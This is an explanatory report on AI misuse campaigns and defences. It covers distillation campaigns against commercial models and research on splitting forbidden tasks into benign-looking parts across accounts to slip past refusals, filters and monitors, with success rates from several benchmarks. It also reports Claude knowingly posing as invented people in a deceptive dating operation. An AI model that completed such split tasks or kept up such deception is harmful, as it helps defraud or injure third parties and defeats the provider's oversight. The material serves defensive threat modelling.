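Google has reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. That is small compared with the figures for Claude, but the counts are hard to compare because each company decides for itself what belongs to a campaign.

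OpenAI's most detailed case dates from July 2026. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, describes an effort to extract *protected reasoning*, the model's internal record of how it works through a task. Johnson (2026) gives the chronology in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI noticed a little activity on 1 July, and it grew slowly. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it had fully stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

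Four prompts per user in two days would not make any account look busy. The method also worked across separate conversations, through a flaw that OpenAI has since fixed, so neither conversation contained the whole extraction. The individual requests were probably not strictly benign, because a reviewer who understood the flaw could have recognised an attempt to exploit it. But OpenAI called the method novel, and a per-event control could have caught it only if its designers had known what to look for. Thousands of new users sending the same kind of prompt would have been a warning even to someone who did not understand the method.

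The campaigns vary greatly in how heavily they used each account. The daily rates below are calculated from the published counts, for traffic where the number of accounts is also known.

| Campaign | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June count | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, September count | May to July | over 151 million | no total given | unknown |
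| Alibaba, peak | one day | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 850 |
| Moonshot, all traffic to Claude | May to July | over 23 million | no total given | unknown |
| Moonshot, forwarded customers | ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no total given | unknown |
| Zhipu, all traffic to Claude | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | no total given | unknown |
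| Zhipu, cleaning of reasoning | ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | about 280, if all went through these accounts |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 | 13 |
| OpenAI's case | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

An analyst looking only for busy accounts would have had a good chance of noticing Alibaba's at their peak, and probably Zhipu's, but would have missed Moonshot's forwarded customers and the attackers who targeted OpenAI. Their accounts were less active than those of many people who use a chatbot at work.

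### What the US government found

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes a 23 April memorandum in which the White House science office reported that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns.

In September, the US signals intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also judge that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

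The most useful finding for modelling such attacks is that, according to the agencies, the companies deliberately divided their work among providers, platforms and routes of access to avoid detection at any single point. DeepSeek's list of sources includes versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, which belong to four US companies. Each provider could have seen at most its own share of the traffic, so the agencies recommend, among other things, that providers compare what they observe.

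A threat model should not rely on the advisory for exactly which data went into which model. The advisory says that DeepSeek drew on a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or combined evidence from different periods. They also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign names only its Opus models. The one attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, which eventually abandoned it. Neither discrepancy undermines the advisory's broad finding.

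### Misuse that no single exchange revealed

Distillation is unusual because the answers are harmless and only their use is in dispute. In other cases, someone used the answers, or might have used them, to harm people directly, but this was not visible in the exchange.

The largest example is the network of fake dating profiles, which Anthropic observed for two weeks in April 2026. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In those two weeks, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real people. The studio also hired people for video calls and other checks that Claude could not handle, about one for every three invented people.

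The studio told the personas never to disclose that they were automated, but someone who knowingly uses a role-play app may want that too. One account would have shown only a companion app with many users, and even all of the studio's messages together might have looked like a successful business. The decisive evidence was what the studio told its customers, which was not in the conversations. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

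The same operation used other companies' models for separate tasks. One suggested replies for the hired workers, and another produced profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had earlier reported that attackers increasingly appeared to use several models. In one case, an influence operation, probably Russian, had ChatGPT write video prompts apparently intended for other companies' models. OpenAI could see the prompts, but the finished videos would have come from systems it didn't control.

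Anthropic's biology cases are more ambiguous, because the research in them might be legitimate. In one, a grant application for virus research came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked every exchange about it, so the per-event control worked. Anthropic investigated further because the research was planned for a military research institute. It found that the platform's developer was sending sensitive requests to other companies' models, where Anthropic's classifier had no effect.

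Another grant application came through a single account belonging to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together, the customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and one of them wrote the whole application in about an hour. A monitor that scored the account as one person would have mixed that customer's work with everyone else's. The session contained all of the relevant text, but the provider did not know the customer's identity. Stolen credentials also hide who is using an account. In one of Anthropic's cybercrime cases, attackers used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so their requests appeared under the name of an innocent organisation.

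The toxin research came from two separate projects. Information the researchers shared with Claude revealed that both belonged to state-supported programmes. One researcher had Claude help write quarterly progress reports and asked it to keep the descriptions of certain materials vague. The link to a state programme and the request for vagueness were visible in the account's history but not in any single technical request. Even the full history did not establish what anyone meant to do with the results.

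Anthropic doesn't claim that these projects were weapons programmes, or that its models had brought a biological attack closer. When it examined 30 days of activity connected with institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These cases seem to be good evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that a classifier alone cannot separate good from bad use. Anthropic wants to add information about accounts and institutions, which would help identify users but would not show what a legitimate laboratory does later.

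### Limits of this record

Most public information about these campaigns comes from the companies they targeted, which have a stake in how people interpret it. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* notes that Anthropic also used its June letter to ask for clearer antitrust rules on sharing information, support export controls on chips, and call for penalties against companies that distil illicitly. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and cheap imitations of its models were a risk to its business.

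These interests matter more for claims about who sent the traffic than for claims about how much there was. A provider can count the requests on its own servers, so the totals are fairly strong evidence of a great deal of coordinated traffic. It is harder to identify the sender. Anthropic says it used network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing with the company's public product plans. These methods are sensible, but outsiders cannot repeat them without the data. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. As Johnson points out, OpenAI published no technical evidence for this attribution, and it told him it was withholding further information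 for security reasons.

Several of the accusers agree. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, says OpenAI's disclosure to a congressional committee about DeepSeek supports the pattern Anthropic described. OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse Moonshot of extracting hidden reasoning in the summer of 2026, and the US agencies name many of the same firms. This agreement makes it less likely that one company simply made a mistake. But the sources are not fully independent. Anthropic shares its findings with other labs and the authorities, and the government has promised to share intelligence with the labs, so some of the agreement may come from people reading the same evidence.

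The accused companies have said little in detail. Alibaba had no comment on the June accusation, according to The Next Web, and Johnson had asked Moonshot for comment when his article appeared. China's commerce ministry responded to the US accusations over Kimi K3 by flatly denying that Chinese companies had distilled US models and arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The second argument is true of distillation in general, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

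Independent researchers were also sceptical. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported in July that some pointed to the lack of evidence and others to the model's technical innovations. The September publications partly answer this criticism by supplying dates, counts and methods. They give less evidence of how much the copied answers improved the rival models, because establishing that requires training records that the accused companies hold. Technical innovations don't rule out copying, since a company can distil heavily and still make real advances of its own.

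The counts also don't show trends reliably. In February, Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. In September, it attributed over 12.1 million to DeepSeek for just two weeks of July. DeepSeek may have expanded its campaign eighty-fold or more, or Anthropic may have become much better at recognising it, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Anthropic gave no estimate of how much traffic it attributed wrongly or failed to attribute.

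The record omits campaigns that nobody detected, which biases it towards extraction, because extraction's volume makes it easier to notice than composition. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025 shows that attackers do use composition, since they divided their work into innocent-looking tasks, but that operation was large and long-running. An attacker who needed only five answers and requested each from a different account would not appear in any of these counts, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

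## Measuring what an attacker gains by splitting a task

Providers' records contain few composition attacks, so most of the evidence on how well these attacks work comes from experiments. An experimenter splits a set of forbidden tasks, gives the parts to a model and measures the attack success rate, the share of tasks the attacker completes. That rate alone doesn't show what the attacker gained. An attacker who completes 70% of the tasks by splitting them has gained almost nothing if they could complete 68% with a model on their own computer.

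Two papers introduced the idea that an attacker can gain by splitting a task. Glukhov, Han and colleagues argued in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) that harmful information can leak through permitted answers. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined two models in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). A strong model with safety training did the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and a weak model without safeguards did the easy but malicious parts. Together they produced insecure code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model alone. A developer who tests each model separately would miss this, since the strong model need never produce anything malicious.

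### Choosing tasks that reveal the gain

Brown and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure, which they call *misuse uplift*. For a set of tasks $T$, it is

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. The weak model represents what the attacker already has.

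Tasks that are too easy hide the gain from splitting, because if the weak model completes most of them, the strong model can add little, however well the attack works. Brown and colleagues found this problem in HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. With a simple jailbreak, most of the models they tested scored above 80% on its questions about cybercrime and about chemical and biological weapons.

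Tasks that the strong model doesn't refuse cause a different problem, because the attacker has no reason to split them. Two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, without refusing, and splitting the questions lowered accuracy. Brown and colleagues therefore criticise Glukhov's team for measuring leakage on WMDP, and Jones's team for using example scripts that strong models would have written on request. The drop in accuracy on WMDP also makes it unlikely that splitting helps merely by giving the models more steps to work through.

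A useful task is therefore one that the weak model fails, the strong model refuses, and a strong model without restrictions can do, which shows that the task is feasible. To find such tasks, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them more harmful, then filtered several thousand candidates down to 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity. They call this collection Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

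Brown and colleagues filtered the questions by keeping those on which three strong models gave the same answer. No expert set the correct answers, so an error shared by all three models would count as correct.

### Results on knowledge questions

For the biology questions, Brown and colleagues compared a direct request, several jailbreaks and a split request. The weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small enough to run on a good home computer. It split each question and combined the answers. Each jailbreak or split could call the strong model at most twelve times per question. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the seven strong models, with the best jailbreak for each and the improved version of splitting.

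| Strong model | Direct request | Best jailbreak | Split request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting had the largest advantage against GPT-5, which refused almost every direct request and resisted the jailbreaks best. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions anyway, an attacker who cared only about success would have done better with a jailbreak.

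The attacker gained less than the 49-point rise in GPT-5's score, from 1.3% to 50.6%, suggests, because a refusal scores zero while a random guess among four options scores 25%. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to chance by itself, and between 28% and 33% when it both split the questions and answered the parts. GPT-5's answers added roughly 17 to 23 points to that second score. With only 50 questions, the choice of questions alone could move a score near 50% by about 14 points in either direction.

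GPT-5 answered only 48% of the parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 42%, so many parts were not benign alone, at least by the strong models' standards. The experiment therefore tested a cruder attack than one made entirely of benign parts. The attacker still did well with half the answers missing, which can happen with knowledge tasks.

The gain also depends on which weak model the attacker has. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger models that anyone can download. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B answered 73% with or without GPT-5, but gained 12 points with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 3.1-405B appeared to gain 37 points from GPT-5, but it started from only 34%, partly because it refused some of the questions. An attacker could remove the safety training behind these refusals with modest effort and would then start from a higher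 baseline.

These results suggest that the gain measured on a fixed set of questions goes out of date, because it shrinks as downloadable models improve, even if the strong model's safeguards stay the same. Brown and colleagues point out that a provider's service can still help an attacker who has an equally good model, for instance because the service runs much faster or has better tools. Their multiple-choice test doesn't measure those advantages.

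The gains were smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them when asked directly. A set of only 15 questions is a weak basis for comparing the two fields.

### Results on tasks that agents carry out

*Hidden in Plain Sight* comes closer to measuring completed crimes than multiple-choice tests do, because its test set requires agents to act. The test set, DecompBench, contains 253 tasks in a simulated company with a working database, code repository, file store and chat system. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, harassment and sabotage, but financial crime and tampering with audit records make up almost half.

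Each agent attempted every task both as a single request and as a series of about six parts. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part, as if the attacker had switched accounts, so only changes to the company's systems carried over. An attempt succeeded only if the agent met every condition on the task's checklist. Fixed rules decided about three quarters of the conditions, and GPT-4o judged the rest at least in part.

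Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%. When the same tasks arrived in parts, these agents refused at least one part in only 6% to 17% of the tasks and completed 43% to 68%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused only 24% of the whole tasks, and its success rate rose from 16% to 32% when the tasks were split.

Three safety filters checked the parts one at a time and passed about 97% of them, and a human checker mostly agreed. Individually, these parts were therefore much closer to benign than those in Brown's experiment. But if the flagged parts were spread randomly across tasks, about one task in six would contain at least one.

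DecompBench also shows that easier tasks can make splitting look less powerful. On MT-AgentRisk, an earlier test set, GPT-5-mini completed 33% of tasks when they were given whole and 49% when they were split. On DecompBench, splitting raised its completion rate from zero to 68%. The two test sets use different splitting methods, so task difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

Refusals accounted for at most a third of agents' failures at split tasks. The rest came from errors such as malformed commands or unconvincing forgeries. Such errors may explain why two of the newest models did worse than smaller ones. Claude Opus 5 completed 43% and GPT-5.6-sol 48%, compared with 68% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. The newer models refused more often, but refusals explain only a third to a half of the difference. After reading the agents' records, the researchers attributed the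 remaining failures to overthinking. Safeguards that depend on an agent's mistakes will probably weaken as agents improve.

The formula $a^n$ from the first section predicts that success falls as the number of parts grows. DecompBench showed no consistent decline, but the tasks with many parts also differed from those with few in other ways, so this is little evidence against the formula.

The weak baseline was a small Llama model with its safety training removed. It never refused, but it completed none of the 253 tasks. This supports the claim that the tasks are hard, but the comparison with the strong agents is uneven because the Llama model attempted whole tasks without a plan, whereas the strong agents received parts that GPT-4o had planned. Some of the measured gain may come from GPT-4o's planning, and giving the same parts to the Llama model would have shown how much.

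One of the seven agents, GLM-5.3, was itself a stronger baseline. Anyone can download it, and it completed 53% of the split tasks, more than Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6-sol. On these figures, an attacker with the hardware to run it privately would have gained nothing by sending the parts to either of those two models, though GPT-5-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 would have added about 15 points. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that splitting defeats refusals, but much weaker evidence that attackers need a closed model to benefit.

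### The effect of separate sessions

An attacker who splits a request words the parts innocently and also keeps them apart. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) isolated the effect of separating the parts by sending the same ones in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, or each to a new agent in its own session. The study tested nine models on one phishing task and one task about an improvised incendiary weapon, with 20 runs for each combination of model, task and delivery method, or 1,080 in total.

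The average success rate was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% over several turns and 37.4% across separate sessions. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts of the task were in separate sessions. This supports the explanation that models refuse more often when their context shows how the parts fit together.

The rise is more certain for separate sessions than for several turns. Isak and Dressman report that the 95% confidence intervals of the three rates do not overlap, but a simple calculation from 360 runs per method gives roughly 15% to 23%, 21% to 31% and 32% to 42%, so the first two overlap slightly. Repeated runs of one model on one task also tend to resemble each other, which makes the true uncertainty larger.

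Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful rise, but a flat rate doesn't always mean that a model resisted the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, produced the main component of the phishing task in 47% of its runs, counting all three methods together. GPT-5.6-sol is a better example of resistance, because its scores on the individual checklist items imply that it never succeeded at either task by any method.

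The same model completed 48% of the split tasks in DecompBench. The two experiments used different tasks, different wording for the parts and different surrounding software. Isak and Dressman also reached the models through GitHub Copilot, a coding product that may have its own safeguards. An assessor who needs a particular model's success rate should therefore not take it from a single test set.

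The percentages from the two studies also can't be compared directly. Isak and Dressman counted a run as a success if it earned half the points on a checklist they had written, whereas DecompBench required every condition to be met. Half a phishing operation may be useless to an attacker or may save most of the work, and a checklist with equal weights can't distinguish the two. Some points were also too easy to earn. GPT-5.6-sol scored on two phishing items in 22% of runs without producing any relevant content, because the items only required that a telltale label be absent. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that the threshold and equal weights are conventions and that other choices would change the rates.

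The experiment also has no weak-model baseline and no comparison with a person using a search engine or a textbook. These gaps matter most for the weapon task, since crude incendiary devices are old and widely described, and the agents could search the web. The rise from 18.7% to 37.4% measures how much more often the safeguards failed, not how much more dangerous the attacker became.

Brown's weak model covers part of this gap, because it can stand in for a person with limited expertise. But it's an imperfect substitute for someone who can look things up, ask a friend or spend a week on the problem. A trial that gave some people access to a strong model and others only ordinary sources would measure the gain more directly, though it would be hard to run safely for the most dangerous tasks.

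### Splitting a change to the defender's own code

The weak-model comparison matters less for deposit attacks, because the attacker may already be able to write insecure code and lack only a way to get it into someone else's project. The relevant comparison is between asking the defender's coding agent for the flaw openly and spreading the flaw over several harmless-looking tasks.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *MOSAIC-Bench*, made this comparison with tickets, short written assignments that software teams use to divide work. Their attacker is someone who can add tickets to a project, such as a malicious employee. They built 199 attacks of three tickets each, covering 31 types of security flaw in web applications. A test program attacked the finished application to check whether the flaw could be exploited. In a reference version of each attack, the application was safe after one or two tickets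 and vulnerable after the third.

Given a change split across several prompts, nine coding agents produced exploitable code in 53% to 86% of cases and refused only twice in nearly 1,800 attempts. When Steinberg and Gal put the whole change into one prompt for four of these agents, they produced exploitable code in 0% to 20% of cases. The two Claude agents mostly refused, while the two OpenAI agents mostly wrote a safer version.

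The measurement of success is unusually solid because it doesn't rely on a model's judgment. Steinberg and Gal repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand and confirmed all of them. The comparison with single prompts is less certain. They describe these prompts as ordinary engineering tickets, but the reason given in several of the refusals they quote is that the request explicitly asks for a vulnerability. If the prompts were that explicit, part of the difference comes from stating the purpose rather than from the number of tickets.

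Steinberg and Gal also tested whether the agents went wrong because each ticket came in a new session. When the agents kept the whole conversation in memory, attack success fell by 23 points for GPT-5.3, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for GPT-5.4. They conclude that memory closes about half of the gap between split and direct requests, but their figures for these four agents give a much smaller share, from 4% to 35%. Even with all three tickets in memory, the agents mostly failed to recognise the flaw, so giving a monitor access to the whole session may not be enough for it to recognise the flaw either.

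The rates apply only to carefully prepared attacks. Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 candidates and kept those that worked reliably and read like normal tickets. They warn against using the results to estimate how often ordinary tickets combine into a flaw. The selection is fairly realistic for a patient attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the project. The tests cover only web applications and include no comparison group of human programmers, who might have built many of the same flaws from the same tickets. Five outside reviewers read the tickets for the 21 attacks that had best escaped detection and mostly found nothing suspicious in them.

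An attacker can also hide something harmful in training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write data that passed a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production, yet made a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in ways its developers did not want. Claude needed many attempts and could practise against the monitor, which is only one of several defences. Passing one monitor is also a lower standard than each example being benign on its own, because a careful human reviewer might still have rejected some of them. Earlier research that they cite comes closer to the higher standard, because it produced broad misalignment from biographical facts that were each innocuous.

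## Writing and scoring a threat model for a whole campaign

Attack success rates from experiments are only one input to a risk assessment. The assessor also has to describe the attack, then estimate how often it might happen and how much damage it would do. The example here is Fernbrook, an invented company that sells access to a coding model. All figures about it are also invented.

### Describing the campaign

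The description starts with the attacker's goal, stated as what the attacker would have at the end. Fernbrook's assessor writes "a working program that secretly copies documents from other people's computers". Sun and colleagues include a task in their formal model only if the service refuses a direct request for it, the attacker's own model can't complete it unaided, and that model can split it into individually benign requests. These conditions exclude attacks in which the provider's model adds nothing and attacks that a better per-event control could stop.

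An extraction goal has to mention permission, because a customer with a licence to distil a model may send the same requests as a rival without one. For this reason, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates authorised from adversarial distillation. The goal should also name the ability the attacker wants, because "copy our model's skill at repairing databases" gives a monitor more to look for than "copy our model". *Caliber* (2026), which concerns services that return numerical scores with their answers, describes an attacker who wants a copy whose outputs match the original's as closely as possible on the inputs that matter for a task.

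Next, the assessor lists the parts that the attacker needs. Sun and colleagues call each part an *operation*. What matters is what an answer lets someone do, so two differently worded requests can supply the same operation, and one long answer can supply several. Fernbrook's assessor lists four operations, which is also the average in Sun's test set:

- find all the documents of certain types on a computer;
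- pack them into an encrypted archive;
- upload the archive in small pieces;
- start automatically when the computer does.

The list should include only what the attack needs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, follow the same rule when they model cyberattacks. They also warn against splitting an attack too finely, because a very detailed list describes one route and misses others that an expert might have allowed for in a broader estimate. For extraction, the assessor instead records how many distinct prompts the attacker needs and whether the answers must include the model's reasoning.

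For each part, the assessor then names the innocent users who want the same thing. People who write photo organisers search for files by type, and people with poor connections upload files in pieces. The assessor should also ask whether any innocent user wants all the parts. At Fernbrook some do, because a backup program needs all four operations, so a complete set held by one person would only be a reason to look more closely. It would prove an attack if, as Sun and colleagues assume, ordinary users never collected every operation of a forbidden task. For extraction, the innocent counterparts are heavy users. *Caliber* assumes that a provider cannot reliably separate them from attackers, because the volume and content of their requests overlap.

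The description also needs to include how many identities and retries the attacker can use. A *linkable group* is the set of requests that a provider can connect through account, payment, network or timing data. The assessor estimates how much it costs to start a new group and what the attacker loses when the filter blocks a request. Both can be tiny for composition. In one of Sun's tests, attackers could try each part up to five times, with a new identity every time. They used between 3.5 and 5.4 identities per campaign on average, depending on the defence. Even a small price per identity adds up for an extraction campaign with thousands of accounts, but the price would have to be very high to stop an attacker who needs only five.

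Then the assessor marks where the access coalition, the party that collects the answers, pools them. Sun and colleagues give each coalition a *ledger*, a list of the operations it has obtained so far. Only allowed answers add their operations to the ledger. The attack succeeds when the ledger contains the full set.

A linkable group can be smaller or larger than an access coalition. An attacker with five unconnected accounts is one coalition spread over five groups, while a reseller's account is one group that may serve a dozen coalitions. A monitor that keeps a separate record for each account will therefore miss the attacker and may mistake the combined activity of the reseller's innocent customers for an attack.

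Finally, the assessor records what the provider can observe at each point.

| Point in the campaign | What Fernbrook can observe |
|---|---|
| The attacker's own model splits the task | Nothing |
| The attacker requests a part | The text, time, account, payment method and network address |
| The filter blocks a request and the attacker tries again | Both requests, but perhaps no connection between them if the attacker changes accounts |
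| The attacker combines the answers | Nothing |
| The attacker uses the program | Perhaps a victim's report, months later |

### How one log can fit two explanations

Suppose a forbidden task needs three operations, and three accounts that the provider cannot connect each request a different one. The same log could come from one attacker or from three unrelated users.

| Account | Request | Decision | Ledger if one attacker holds all the accounts | Ledger if three strangers hold them |
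|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Allowed | A | First person: A |
| 2 | B | Allowed | A, B | Second person: B |
| 3 | C | Allowed | A, B, C (complete) | Third person: C |

The provider has only the first three columns, which are the same in both cases. Sun and colleagues prove that a monitor working from such a log will make the same decisions whichever explanation is true. Further analysis of the same requests doesn't help, because a classifier's score, a summary or a draft answer would also be the same in both cases. Even a perfect analysis of every request would show only that the three answers complete the task, not whether anyone has all three.

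Which explanation is more likely depends on how common the requests are. If few customers ask for A, B or C, three such requests within an hour are suspicious, but if thousands ask for each every day, coincidence is the better explanation. To settle the question, the provider needs a different kind of evidence, such as a payment card shared by all three accounts.

In the threat model, the assessor should therefore judge success by the attacker's ledger, even though the provider can't observe it. An assessor who judges each account separately would conclude that Fernbrook's attacker never gets more than a quarter of the program.

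### Scoring campaigns instead of requests

Many organisations rate risks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Fernbrook receives about 40,000 requests a day for the four operations, and no single answer does any harm. On the grid, the likelihood is "frequent" and the impact is "negligible", so the risk is rated low.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) cites evidence that such grids produce arbitrary and inconsistent results, and recommends modelling frequency and loss with numbers. That is good advice, but numbers alone would not fix Fernbrook's entry. The company receives 14.6 million of these requests a year, and if the loss from each is zero, the total loss is also zero.

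Scoring whole attack techniques is better than scoring single requests, which have no success rate of their own. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) automates this for machine-learning systems. The system's owner answers a questionnaire with one type of attacker in mind, and the framework scores each technique by how feasible it is, how often it succeeded in published research, and how much damage it would do. But the questions about damage concern the integrity, privacy and availability of the system being assessed. An attack that used Fernbrook's model to help rob a third party could still get a low score, because the model would keep working normally and reveal none of its own secrets.

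An assessor working from a list of techniques can also count one campaign twice. Huwyler's taxonomy lists extraction attacks under adversarial threats and model theft under threats to intellectual property, and a distillation campaign fits both.

The remedy is to make the campaign the unit of every number:

$$\text{expected annual loss} = F \times P \times L,$$

where $F$ is the number of campaigns a year, $P$ is the probability that a campaign reaches its goal, and $L$ is the loss when it does. Murray and colleagues calculate risk in this way and split $F$ into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. This is useful because AI could increase either one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also multiplies attack volume, success probability and harm, but counts only the additional attacks that AI makes possible. Sun's condition that the attacker's own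 model must fail has a similar purpose, since it keeps Fernbrook's assessor from counting programs that the attacker could have produced anyway.

The assessor also has to decide whose losses count. Most of the harm from Fernbrook's program would fall on the people whose documents it copied. If the company counted only its own legal costs, $L$ might be close to zero for most campaigns.

### The chance of completing a task

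The product formula $a^n$, which gives the chance of getting every part of a task, extends to repeated tries and to parts that differ in difficulty. If the system allows a request for part $i$ with probability $a_i$, and the attacker can try each of the $n$ parts up to $R$ times, then

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-a_i)^R\right].$$

The term $(1-a_i)^R$ is the chance that every try for one part fails. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of getting that part at least once, and multiplying the results for all the parts gives the chance of getting the full set. Suppose Fernbrook's filter allows 70% of requests for each of the four parts. The chance that five tries in a row fail is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%, so the attacker gets each part about 99.76% of the time and all four parts about 99% of the time.

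| Tries per part | Chance of getting all four parts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 99% |

The attacker rarely needs all twenty tries. Most parts take only one or two, so a campaign averages about six requests.

The 70% figure is generous to the defender, because few companies would accept a filter that also blocked about 30% of the matched benign requests. The safety filters tested on DecompBench passed about 97% of the parts. At that rate, an attacker would get all four parts on the first try 89% of the time.

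The formula assumes that each try has the same chance of success whatever happened before, and that success with one part doesn't affect the others. Either assumption can be wrong. If repeated tries tend to have the same outcome, the formula overestimates the attacker's chance of success. For example, if the filter always gives the same decision on the same text, resending a blocked request unchanged doesn't help, and the chance stays at 24%. If the parts tend to succeed or fail together, the formula underestimates the attacker's chance. For example, if one way of presenting a request works either for all four parts or for none, the chance of success on the first try is 70% instead of 24%.

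Sun and colleagues' results show how large the error can be. One monitor they tested judged each request together with a running summary of related earlier ones. On unfamiliar types of task, it blocked about 30% of the attackers' first requests, much like Fernbrook's filter. The formula predicts more than 99% success after five tries, but the attackers reached only 68%. Some parts were probably much harder to get than others, and blocked requests stayed in the monitor's history, where they could count against later ones. The monitor limited the attackers' success partly by refusing 16% of the matched benign requests. The general version of the formula in Sun's paper allows for such effects by giving each try its own probability, which depends on earlier failures.

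A provider can avoid some of this guesswork by staging attacks on its own system. If testers run whole campaigns with one, two and five tries per part, the results will reflect any dependence, which they would miss by measuring $a$ on isolated requests and applying the formula.

An attacker who receives all the answers may still not have a working program. Sun and colleagues started with 491 tasks and requested each part once, with no monitor. The answers produced a working result for 262 tasks, or 53%. About 86% of the individual answers passed their tests, and the tasks had 4.4 parts on average, so the product rule would predict 51%. The rule therefore seems to describe errors in the answers fairly well, even though it failed badly for repeated tries against the monitor with a history. An attacker who tests each answer and asks again when it fails would do better than 53%. Fernbrook's assessor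 therefore uses 60%, and multiplying this by the 99% chance of getting the parts gives a $P$ of about 60%.

Some goals can be reached by more than one route. For example, the attacker might e-mail the stolen documents instead of uploading them. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that all fail, so two routes with a 24% chance each give a combined chance of 42%. Routes that share parts are not independent. Murray and colleagues calculate the shared parts once and combine only the parts that differ. Fernbrook's assessor would have to do the same, because the two routes share three of their four parts.

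### Loss as a curve for extraction

An extraction campaign is never complete, because each additional answer slightly improves the copy. Instead of using $P \times L$, the assessor therefore defines a curve $L(v)$, the loss when the attacker has collected $v$ useful answers, and averages it over the volumes the attacker might reach before the provider stops the campaign.

Halving the volume halves the loss only if the curve is a straight line through zero, and there is little reason to expect that. Suppose Fernbrook's loss grows by the same amount with each tenfold increase in volume above 1,000 answers:

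$$L(v) = c\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{v}{1{,}000}\right).$$

Fernbrook loses $3c$ from a million answers and $2.7c$ from half a million, so stopping half the traffic prevents only a tenth of the loss. Halving prevents a larger share at smaller volumes, such as 30% of the loss when 10,000 answers are cut to 5,000.

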